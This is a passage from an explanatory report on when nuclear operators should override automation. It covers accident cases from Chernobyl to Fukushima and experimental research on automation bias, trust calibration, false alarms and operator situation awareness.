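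The group withdrew much of that account six years later, in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The chief engineer had authorised the crew to switch off the emergency cooling, as the test procedure required, and the group believed this had no effect on the accident. The procedures also allowed the crew to block the trip that would have shut down the reactor when its last turbine stopped. The group had written in 1986 that this trip would have saved the reactor, but it no longer thought so by 1992, because shutting the reactor down could itself cause a power surge.

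The surge came from the design of the control rods. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. As a fully withdrawn rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the chain reaction there sped up before the absorber arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds. The reactor was also in a state in which extra boiling raised its power, which caused more boiling. The group thought the shutdown command may well have been the decisive factor. The designers had known about the problem with the rods since tests at another plant in 1983, but they had not changed the rods or restricted how far operators could withdraw them.

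The crew could not easily have seen the danger. The key quantity was the reactivity margin, roughly how much neutron absorption the inserted rods were still providing, expressed as a number of standard rods. The crew let it fall below the minimum of 15. But the computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation and became unreliable during the test. The operators also thought the limit was there to keep power even across the core, and did not know that a low margin made a shutdown dangerous. The designers had not connected the margin to the automatic protection.

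The crew had still run the reactor at half power for about 11 hours without emergency cooling, which was not part of the test plan. The IAEA group called this a sign of a poor safety culture, but it is not evidence that the trips the crew blocked would have prevented the explosion.

### Two cases for the human

Davis-Besse, on Lake Erie in Ohio, has a reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. At 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985, one of its two main feedwater pumps failed, and the reactor tripped 30 seconds later. The main steam valves then closed unnecessarily, cutting off the steam that drove the other pump. The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) uses plant records and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

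An operator saw the water level falling in both steam generators and knew that the auxiliary feedwater would soon start automatically. He was trained to start a system by hand if it was about to start anyway. But he pressed the top pair of buttons on the panel instead of the fourth, and so signalled that both generators had broken steam lines. The control system responded correctly to that signal and shut off the water to both.

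He had very little to gain by pressing the buttons himself. The automatic logic had begun to start the feedwater for one generator four seconds before he pressed them, and it sent the signal for the other five seconds after. His mistaken signal took priority over both automatic signals. The buttons were small, poorly labelled and at knee height on a back panel. He had never used them, and the simulator he trained on did not include them. The company had told the NRC in January that the panel needed correcting, and planned to do the work in late 1986.

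The shift supervisor reversed the error within about a minute. That would have been enough if the equipment had worked, but two valves failed to reopen and both auxiliary pumps had stopped because their turbines ran too fast. By 1:44 the crew had tried everything they could from the control room.

They sent people running to locked rooms deep in the plant. Two operators opened the stuck valves in about three and a half minutes. The assistant shift supervisor opened four more valves and fitted fuses to bring a spare electric pump into service. He did that job in about four minutes, though others had needed 15 to 20 in rehearsals. In the pump rooms, two operators struggled to restart turbines that neither had restarted before, until a more experienced colleague arrived with a valve wrench.

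The plant had gone nearly 12 minutes without feedwater. According to the manufacturer's analysis, the core would have begun to emerge from the water after about 37 minutes if nobody had acted. The operators therefore deserve credit for the recovery, though one of them had contributed to the loss of feedwater. The NRC investigators mainly blamed the company's superficial maintenance.

Another decision worked out partly by luck. Once both steam generators were dry, the emergency procedure called for the crew to pump water through the reactor and release it through the relief valve. This would have spilled radioactive water into the containment and shut the plant for days. The supervisor waited because he believed feedwater was about to return, and it did. But he did not know the generators had already met the procedure's definition of "dry". One of its limits was a water level of 8 inches,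 which nobody could read accurately on a gauge that ran from 0 to 250 inches.

At Forsmark 1 in Sweden, the automation did too little. On 25 July 2006 a short circuit in the switchyard disturbed the plant's electrical system, which had four separate emergency divisions. The battery-backed supplies in two of them failed from the same cause, and the diesel generators in those divisions did not take over. NS Energy reports that two divisions of the plant's 500-volt network were without power for about 22 minutes, until staff switched them by hand. World Nuclear News' *Forsmark investigation* (2007) describes operators starting the diesels manually, whereas the European Nuclear Society describes a manual connection.

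The operators were right to intervene, but meltdown was not imminent, because the other two diesels had started promptly and kept the reactor safe. The official event report, archived by the Laka Foundation, describes the core cooling as "more than adequate". The operators restored the margin against a further failure. According to the same report, the crew had difficulty supervising the plant because the power failure had also removed many of their indications. The equipment and some of the evidence for checking it were therefore dependent, since one fault disabled both.

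The Swedish regulator required secure control room displays before the reactor could restart, according to its message to the electricity market, which Nord Pool (2006) relayed. The regulator also criticised the plant's management for taking until the next day to order a full cold shutdown.

### A mixed case

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had a cooling system called an isolation condenser. Steam from the reactor flowed through pipes in a tank of water, condensed, and ran back without a pump. The system had two trains, A and B, which operators controlled by opening and closing valves.

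The earthquake of 11 March 2011 struck at 2:46 p.m., and the condenser started automatically six minutes later. It cooled the reactor faster than the plant's limit of 55°C an hour, which protects the reactor vessel's thick steel from stress. Operators shut off train B at 3:03 and used train A intermittently to control the pressure until the tsunami arrived about half an hour later, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

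Stopping the condenser was reasonable given what the operators knew. It worked, they could restart it with a switch, and they had no reason to expect to lose electrical power. When the tsunami cut the power, train A happened to be off. Leaving it on might not have helped, because the condenser's leak-detection logic was designed to close the valves if its own power failed.

The more serious problem came afterwards, when the valve lamps were dark and the crew could not tell whether the condenser was running. Some lamps came back at about 6:18 p.m. and showed closed valves. The operators opened them and saw steam outside the building, as they would expect from a working condenser. Then the steam dwindled, and at 6:25 they closed one of the valves again, worried that the condenser's tank had run dry.

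They were probably wrong about the tank. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later concluded that the condenser could have kept cooling if that valve had stayed open. It is less clear that this would have saved the core. A press statement by TEPCO (2011) quotes a Japanese government safety body's analysis that restarting the condenser within an hour of the tsunami would have prevented the meltdown, but by 6:25 nearly three hours had passed.

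### What could each crew check?

| Event | What misled or hampered the crew | Independent evidence within reach | Whose decision was better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island 2 | Pressuriser level; lamp showing a command | Plenty, but the crew explained it away | The automation's |
| Chernobyl 4 | Late, unreliable calculation of the reactivity margin | Very little | Neither; the shutdown system was itself dangerous |
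| Davis-Besse | Badly arranged buttons; unreadable gauge | Good on feedwater, poor on whether the generators were dry | The automation's at first, then the operators' |
| Forsmark 1 | Many indications lost | Partial | The operators' |
| Fukushima Daiichi 1 | Valve lamps lost | Almost none apart from steam outside | Unclear before the tsunami; the later closure was probably wrong |

Independent evidence helped, but it was not enough at Three Mile Island. Different instruments showed several signs of a leak, but the crew lacked the training to put them together. At Davis-Besse, the operators knew what a loss of feedwater looked like, and the people they sent could see and turn the valves themselves.

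It also matters whether an override adds protection or takes it away. The successful actions at Davis-Besse and Forsmark supplied water or electricity that the automation had failed to deliver, whereas operators at Three Mile Island cut the water it was delivering. An operator who starts a spare pump needs to know only that water is not arriving, and is unlikely to do much harm if mistaken. Stopping an injection safely requires knowing that the reactor has enough water and is not losing it, which is much harder to establish. This supports the British rule, although even an attempt to add protection can remove it, as happened when an operator pressed the wrong buttons at Davis-Besse.

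These cases offer little evidence on the strongest argument for human override, which is that automation can itself cause harm, as it did in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. The closest example is an operator closing the backup valve behind a relief valve that opened automatically and stuck open.

### What changed after 1979

A relief valve also stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1985, after opening for the third time during a loss of feedwater. An operator began to close the backup valve 24 seconds after the relief valve opened, compared with more than two hours at Three Mile Island. The event is therefore a useful test of the reforms that American plants made between the two accidents.

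One reform was to show the position of the relief valve more directly. Davis-Besse had installed acoustic monitors, which detect the sound of flow through the valve, but the operator did not look at them. Their meters were half an inch wide and about seven feet from where he stood. He looked at the old indicator, which again showed only the command sent to the valve, and at the pressuriser level, which had misled the crew in 1979. He concluded that the relief valve was closed, but he shut the backup valve as a precaution because the pressure was still falling.

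At Davis-Besse, the operator's training probably helped him more than the new meters, which showed how close the coolant was to boiling. The NRC investigators found that three reforms had helped the crew: better training on how the plant behaves during a disturbance, new emergency procedures and the meters. They considered the training the most important. The meters combine temperature and pressure, which the operators at Three Mile Island had to do in their heads. The coolant at Davis-Besse reached about 594°F (312°C). Water at that temperature boils if the pressure drops to 1,460 psi, but the pressure stayed above that, so the coolant remained liquid.

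The new procedures were based on symptoms, which the crew could observe directly. Older ones dealt with particular events, such as a broken pipe, so a crew had to diagnose the event before they could choose a procedure. At Davis-Besse, for example, a new section called "Lack of Heat Transfer" applied when the steam generators stopped removing heat, whatever the cause. The shift supervisor recalled that under the old system "we would have to be in maybe two, three, four procedures".

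The NRC also wanted a safety parameter display, a screen that shows the most important measurements and their trends together. It would have shown the crew that the steam generators were dry, but both of its channels were out of service that night. The operators had long since stopped relying on it, and the rules did not require it to work. The shift technical advisor, another reform, was asleep in a building half a mile away when the reactor tripped. He reached the control room about 15 minutes later, when the recovery was nearly over, and spent his time on emergency notifications.

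The rules on stopping injection address the mistake at Three Mile Island most directly. Under the 1979 guidelines, a crew could stop the pumps only if several measurements showed it was safe. When the Three Mile Island crew cut the injection, the pressure was low and falling, and both steam generators had boiled dry. The coolant reached its boiling point about a minute later. Only the pressuriser level suggested that there was enough water, and under the new rule a crew could no longer stop the pumps on that reading alone.

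### Why counting such cases proves little

Operators had already made the same mistake at Davis-Besse in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, the pressuriser level rose as the pressure fell, and operators wrongly interfered with the injection. No serious harm followed because the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and the crew closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that at full power, fuel damage would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable". According to the President's Commission, neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told other plants what operators should do in that situation.

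Successful interventions can leave even less of a record. If an operator notices a sluggish valve and opens it by hand, the only trace may be a line in a logbook. A needless intervention that does no damage may not be recorded at all.

An invented example shows how much this can distort the apparent error rate. Suppose operators override automation 1,000 times and are right in 900 cases. Ten of the 100 wrong overrides cause serious events, and investigators examine all ten. They examine only 1 in 100 of the other cases, which gives nine correct overrides and about one harmless mistake. Operators are then wrong in 11 of the roughly 20 published cases. A reader would conclude that overrides are wrong more than half the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent. If investigators wrote up rescues more often than harmless mistakes, the published cases could instead make operators look more reliable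 than they are.

Judgements about individual cases can also change, as they did for Chernobyl between 1986 and 1992. Accident investigations are good evidence of how an override goes wrong. To estimate how often people wrongly override automation or wrongly follow it, researchers need experiments in which they control when the automation fails and record every response.

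## Why do people accept wrong automated advice and reject right advice?

Psychologists have run experiments of this kind since the early 1990s, mostly with students and airline pilots. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) helps to explain their results. Bainbridge drew on research in process plants and cockpits to argue that automating a job tends to make the human part of it harder.

### What automation leaves to the operator

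Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer automates whatever he knows how to automate and leaves the operator the remaining tasks, which nobody planned as a job. The operator usually ends up watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over manual control requires skill, which fades without practice. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles quickly. Inexperienced operators overshoot, and the output swings back and forth. Someone who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner again, and will struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also have to take over mainly when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

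Knowledge of the plant fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills that operators had gained by running them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. An operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

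Watching automation is harder than it looks. Laboratory studies have shown that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the attention problem, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

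Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions an impossible task for the operator. Designers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, using the same judgement that the designers thought inadequate.

Bainbridge's conclusion is too strong for many control room checks, because an operator who can't adjust a feedwater valve as well as the controller can still see that the water level in the steam generator is falling. It applies fully when checking an answer means redoing the reasoning, as with a diagnosis that combines dozens of readings.

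Bainbridge wanted reliable automatic protection, whatever it cost, for failures that develop within seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor. She doubted that procedures were enough for unfamiliar events, because they cannot cover every case and operators have to fill the gaps. Since good automation gives operators few chances to practise, she thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on training. Nuclear plants have largely accepted this, and American crews typically train for about one week in every five or six, much of it on a simulator. The wider problem remains, though. *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a retrospective on Bainbridge's paper, is subtitled "Still Unresolved After All These Years".

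### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two opposite errors in using automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that people miss its failures. Disuse is neglecting it when it would help. They also used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without considering how this affects the operator's job.

Bainbridge had already described disuse. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She also cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse. People still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. Disuse had far worse consequences at Three Mile Island, where the crew throttled the emergency injection.

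### The automation bias experiments

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied misuse in a series of experiments for NASA. *Automation Bias*, which they wrote with colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias produces. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

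*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a test of 80 students on a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map, and responded when a gauge moved into the red. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenter warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

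| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 for wrong instructions follows from the other scores by subtraction.)

People with the automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for people without it. Those with the aid followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these people followed all six. They still did better overall than people without the aid, because its 88 correct prompts helped them more than its 12 errors hurt.

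People using the aid added almost nothing as a check on it. A device that simply carried out the aid's instructions would have handled 88 events correctly, and people using the aid handled 88.7. They caught between five and six of the aid's 12 errors but mishandled five of the events it had got right. On the 12 events the aid got wrong, unaided people failed under 2 per cent of the time and aided people failed 53 per cent of the time. THERP's formula for high dependence would predict 51 per cent. The close match is probably a coincidence, but the aid created that much dependence without sharing any sensors with the person checking it.

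Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs and found no difference in either kind of error. Individuals and pairs together averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. The second member of each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, which may have distracted them, but the result fits Cymek's finding that people put less effort into shared monitoring. Neither telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made a significant difference.

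Professional pilots made the same errors in Mosier and Skitka's flight simulator experiment. They missed roughly half of the problems that the automation failed to flag, and all those who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down. Pilots also tended to remember signs of a fire that the simulator had never shown, so a crew's memory of what they saw may be unreliable evidence in an incident investigation.

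People may make commission errors because they never look at the other evidence, or because they look and give it too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios. In one, 61 students imagined themselves as the shift supervisor of a nuclear plant. For half of them, the computer reported a coolant failure and recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges looked normal, and for the rest, the gauges showed the problem but the computer did not. The students also read how often each source was right, which was either 80 or 90 per cent of the time.

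The students followed the computer and the gauges about equally, averaging 0.04 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). They favoured whichever source called for a shutdown, especially when a missed fault could expose the public to radiation. Skitka concluded that people weigh the evidence fairly when it is all in front of them, and that commission errors come mainly from not looking at all of it. But the students were reading scenarios, with no time pressure or competing tasks.

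### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered a single explanation for both errors in a 2010 review. People with several tasks shift their attention from the one that automation seems to be handling to those that need them. If nothing goes wrong, that choice looks correct and they repeat it. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, people were poor at spotting failures of an automated engine monitor while they were also steering and managing fuel by hand. They spotted nearly all the failures when monitoring was their only task.

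This explains why expertise gives limited protection. An expert who has long used a reliable machine has good reason to look elsewhere, however well they could do the task unaided. It also explains why pairs do poorly, since each member has other work and can assume that the machine and the colleague are both monitoring.

People may accept wrong advice even after looking at the right instrument. In a later study by Manzey and colleagues, some of the people who followed a wrong diagnosis had called up all the readings needed to disprove it. Skitka's explanation, that people don't look, therefore explains only some of the errors. The circuit-board experiment also suggests this.

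Difficulty of verification may also matter. Research on aviation and industry had mostly found automation bias in people doing several tasks at once, but studies in healthcare found it in people doing only one. In a 2017 review of 40 studies, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera attributed this difference to how hard the advice was to verify. Comparing a gauge with its limit takes a single look, whereas checking a proposed prescription means finding several facts and working out what they imply together, which can take up a person's attention by itself. This explanation is less certain than an experimental result because the studies being compared also differed in other ways. If it is right, operators who reliably confirm that a reactor has tripped could still be poor at checking an automated diagnosis, even with nothing else to do.

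### How trust rises and falls

Much of the early research on trust in automation used a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. In experiments published in 1996, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray had people operate one with an automatic pump that sometimes performed badly. People's trust depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one with no effect on the plant's output. The more people trusted the automation, the more they used it and the less they monitored it. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component but not to independent components.

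Moray ran a similar plant with John Lee in 1992. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the design. People completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. They could run each of two pumps and a heater automatically or by hand. A pump failed on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gradually while the pumps worked and fell sharply at each fault. Lee and Moray modelled trust after each trial as depending on trust after the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred, so a fault also affected trust in later trials.

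In 1994 Lee and Moray found that people tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and took manual control when the reverse was true. Combined with Bainbridge's argument, this suggests that operators who lose practice also lose confidence, so they leave more to the automation and practise even less.

Yang and her colleagues measured how much people's trust in a computer changes after each correct or wrong suggestion. In their experiment, 75 people tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, received the computer's suggestion, gave a final answer and then rated their trust from 0 to 100. A correct suggestion raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. At those rates, it takes about three correct suggestions to make up for one wrong one.

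Trust also depended on the outcome. When people had been right at first and the computer then suggested the wrong picture, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer but only 3.7 if they kept the right one, even though the computer had made the same mistake in both cases. In a plant, operators might learn too little about a system's reliability from a false actuation that did no harm.

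Over a whole session, people did come to trust more accurate aids more. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 for an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time, 74 for one that was right 80 per cent of the time and 82 for one that was right 90 per cent of the time. A nuclear operator gets much less feedback, because a protection system may act only a few times in a career. The crew's trust in it therefore has to come largely from other sources.

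John Lee and Katrina See listed three such bases of trust in 2004. Performance is what the automation does and how well it has done it. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it. Suppose a tool has correctly diagnosed 50 simulated leaks. An operator who knows only this record may trust it during an earthquake. An operator who also knows that it compares pressures between generators will doubt it when an electrical fault has disabled half the pressure instruments. One who knows that it was built for leaks at full power will be wary of using it during shutdown. Operators need to know all three to calibrate their trust, which means matching it to how reliable the machine is in the current situation.

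Researchers measure trust with a single rating, as Yang and colleagues did, or with questionnaires. Muir and Moray's questionnaire includes questions about how well people can predict the machine's behaviour and how much faith they have that it will cope with situations they have not yet seen. But ratings can be a poor guide to behaviour. Skitka's participants trusted their aid too little, estimating that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

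Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibration is useful only for well-defined problems, where an answer can turn out right or wrong. Whether a valve is shut is one such problem. The Davis-Besse supervisor faced a different kind of problem when he had to choose between waiting for feedwater and releasing radioactive water into the containment. It would have helped him to have an accurate forecast of when the feedwater would return and to know how far to trust it, but he would still have had to decide how much risk to accept.

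### Why operators ignore alarms that are right

Distrust can also come from simple arithmetic. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks that a monitoring system makes. The system catches 99 per cent of faults and sounds falsely in 1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them. It also sounds for 999 of the 99,900 checks without a fault. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are therefore real, or 9 per cent. As a formula:

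*P*(fault given alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 91 per cent of the time but ignore 99 real faults. Psychologists call the tendency to ignore alarms after repeated false ones the cry-wolf effect. The Three Mile Island crew discounted the hot relief pipe for a similar reason.

Making the alarm more sensitive would barely help, because even if it caught every fault, only 9 per cent of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to 50 per cent. With a second, independent alarm of the same quality, the two would sound together for about 98 real faults and only 10 times when there was no fault, so 91 per cent of joint alarms would be real. But if the two alarms shared a faulty sensor, their false alarms would coincide and the benefit would disappear.

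Designers of safety equipment have good reason to accept false alarms, since missing a fault is usually worse. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, keeping misses low when hazards are rare raises the false alarm rate further. It also cites a 1985 analysis by Robert Sorkin and David Woods, which found that a person and an alarm together outperform the person alone only if false alarms are fairly infrequent.

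False alarms mainly make people slower to act when the alarm sounds, while misses make them less willing to rely on the alarm when it is silent. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, note that the reason for this difference remains unclear. False alarms may be more noticeable than misses, or the two may affect trust differently. Jackson and colleagues studied this with a simulated task of steering drones to avoid collisions.

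In the worked example, a fault is present in only about 1 of every 99,000 checks in which the alarm stays silent. An operator could reasonably learn to doubt the alarm when it sounds and to stop looking for faults when it doesn't. The alarm would then encourage both disuse and omission errors in the same person.

### Nurses and physicians given wrong advice

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each assessed ten past intensive-care cases, rating their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Some cases came with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, some with notes marking the relevant vital signs, some with both and some with neither.

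The most accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 53 to 67 per cent, and the most misleading ones worsened it by 96 to 120 per cent. Participants repeatedly mistook emergencies for routine cases and routine cases for emergencies. They handled many of these cases easily without AI, yet failed to correct the wrong predictions when they saw them.

Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference, so relevant evidence on the screen did not protect people here as it had in Skitka's scenarios. Skitka's participants were told how reliable each source was, while the nurses had to work out whether the AI was wrong. Morey and colleagues found that the nurses could not do this reliably, but saw no sign that they had stopped trying. The study included only a dozen licensed nurses, too few to show how much experience helps.

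In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time. When they were wrong, the least experienced group was right 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced group 46 per cent.

Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians with such training a set of cases with advice from a language model. Physicians who received only correct advice scored about 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73 per cent.

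Disagreeing with a machine can also mean extra work. *Bias in the Loop* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. In a control room, accepting a recommendation may likewise take one click, while rejecting it means finding another procedure and explaining the choice to the supervisor.

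### What happens with months of use

Most experiments last an hour or two, whereas an operator may use the same system for years. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the advice. The paper proposes better ways to run such trials but reports no new experiment on people.

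Wang and Baiocchi divide the overall effect of an aid into an immediate effect, which is the difference the aid makes the first time somebody uses it, and a habituation effect, which is the further change that comes with repeated use. They define a separate "skilling" effect as the difference in performance between people who lose the aid after long use and people who never had it. If the first group does worse, they have lost skill, as Bainbridge predicted.

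One of their models shows how automation bias could build up. With invented numbers, suppose a person would agree with the machine's recommendation 70 per cent of the time without seeing it. Seeing it for the first time raises this to 80 per cent, and long exposure adds up to 15 points more:

*P*(agree) = 0.70 + 0.10 + 0.15*S*

Here *S* measures past exposure, from 0 for none to 1 for constant use. If each new decision counts for a tenth of *S*, agreement reaches 90 per cent after ten assisted decisions and eventually approaches 95. The model assumes that people agree equally often whether the machine is right or wrong, so the person would reject one wrong recommendation in five at first, but only one in twenty after long use.

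A common type of trial, in which researchers switch the aid on at random for half of the decisions, would miss part of this change. *S* stays around 0.5, and agreement on assisted decisions settles near 87 or 88 per cent, well below the level under constant use. Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving some people the aid throughout and others never, while the rest gain or lose it at staggered times. They also model people who grow tired of alerts and people who learn when the aid is reliable. Habituation may go in any of these directions, and most existing trials cannot show which is most common.

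### Is it a bias, or sensible reliance?

Some researchers object to the word "bias". If an aid is usually right and checking takes effort, a sensible person will check only some of the time and will occasionally miss an error. Moray argued that someone who looks at each instrument exactly as often as its reliability warrants will still miss a failure that happens between looks, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often the person should have looked.

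Skipping a check can look very reasonable because of the time checking takes. Suppose advice is wrong 1 time in 1,000, a check takes four minutes, and it catches 90 per cent of errors. People would spend about 74 hours checking for each error they catch. That much time is hard to justify when checking the results of a document search, but easy when the advice is to stop emergency cooling.

Skitka's first experiment gives the objection some support, since people did better with the aid than without it. They responded correctly to about 11 more events than unaided people when its prompts were right, and to about six fewer when it was wrong. The aid was therefore worth having unless each of the six errors it caused did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as each of the 11 it prevented. In a nuclear plant, the difference in harm could be far greater, because the automation handles routine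 events well and the human check exists for the rare ones that could damage the core.

But the experiment also suggests that people relied on the aid more than was sensible. The gauges were on the same screen, and participants knew they were always accurate. The attention they saved by not looking at the gauges did not measurably improve their performance on the joystick task. By checking the gauges, they could have caught more of the aid's errors and still benefited from its correct prompts. The nurses' results are even harder to explain as a sensible way to save effort, because Morey and colleagues found that wrong predictions changed how the nurses assessed patients, and found no evidence that they were trying less.

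Little of this evidence comes from nuclear crews. Even the supervisors in Skitka's reactor scenario were students. Licensed operators practise with failed instruments, follow procedures that call for checks and say their findings aloud to colleagues, which should help them. But the laboratory aids were wrong in 6 to 30 per cent of cases, which often reminded people to be careful. Plant automation fails much less often, so operators have more reason to stop checking and fewer chances to learn what a failure looks like.

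## Do nuclear operators lose track of the plant as more is automated?

Experiments with licensed nuclear crews are rare. In the main one, operators' awareness of the plant improved as automation took over more of a procedure, the opposite of what laboratory research predicts. But the crews faced faults in the plant, not in the automation, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether a crew would notice that the automation was wrong.

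Situation awareness means knowing what state the plant is in, what that state means and what will happen next. If a steam generator tube breaks, for example, an operator may notice the rising water level without attributing it to a broken tube, or identify the cause without expecting the generator to overfill.

### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 the psychologists Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They were testing a prediction called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation should improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but performance should drop further when it fails, because the operator has lost track of what the system was doing.

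The experiments measured such different things that Onnasch and her colleagues could not average the results. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and then by outcome, counting two outcomes as tied unless they differed significantly. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the outcome rises with every step up in automation and −1 if it falls with every step. If the outcome is better in the most automated of three conditions than in the other two, which tie, tau is 0.82.

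| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages fit the prediction, but the one for awareness only just reached statistical significance. Five of the 11 experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

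The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In these experiments, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues therefore advised designers to keep people involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over. The evidence for this advice is limited, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, two of the four researchers, had co-written both studies.

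### The Halden experiment

In 2002, licensed crews carried out procedures at four degrees of automation at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. They worked in a full-scope simulator, which models the whole plant. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) later used the data to test the lumberjack effect, although the experiment had not been designed to do so.

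*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a reply to the original study by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes the set-up ("DOA" is degree of automation). Crews ran test procedures on the system that relieves pressure in the plant, and had to deal with a valve that did not close. They worked manually in one condition, and a computerised procedure system did progressively more of the work in the other three, with eight crews in each condition.

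The researchers recorded response times, scored how well crews did the task, and asked operators about their workload. To measure awareness, they asked operators how important particular plant measurements were in the current situation. Operators also rated how far the automation had left them "out of the loop", meaning cut off from what the system was doing.

Operators' awareness rose with the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the changes the lumberjack effect predicts in workload or in how operators handled failures. They concluded that predictions from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to complex work.

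The rise in awareness was not as clear as this suggests. The statistics appear in a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. The probability of getting differences this large by chance was 0.05, which is right at the usual limit for significance. The slides give an effect size of 0.30, but that figure comes from a separate test for a steady trend across the four conditions. The standard conversion from the overall test gives a smaller one:

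*η*² = (3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63) ≈ 0.11

On this measure, the degree of automation accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation that the test considers. It had a larger effect on the operators' out-of-the-loop ratings, with an effect size of 0.20 on the same measure. As the lumberjack effect predicts, operators felt more cut off as automation increased, even though they got better at judging which measurements mattered.

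### Other tests from the same laboratory and from EDF

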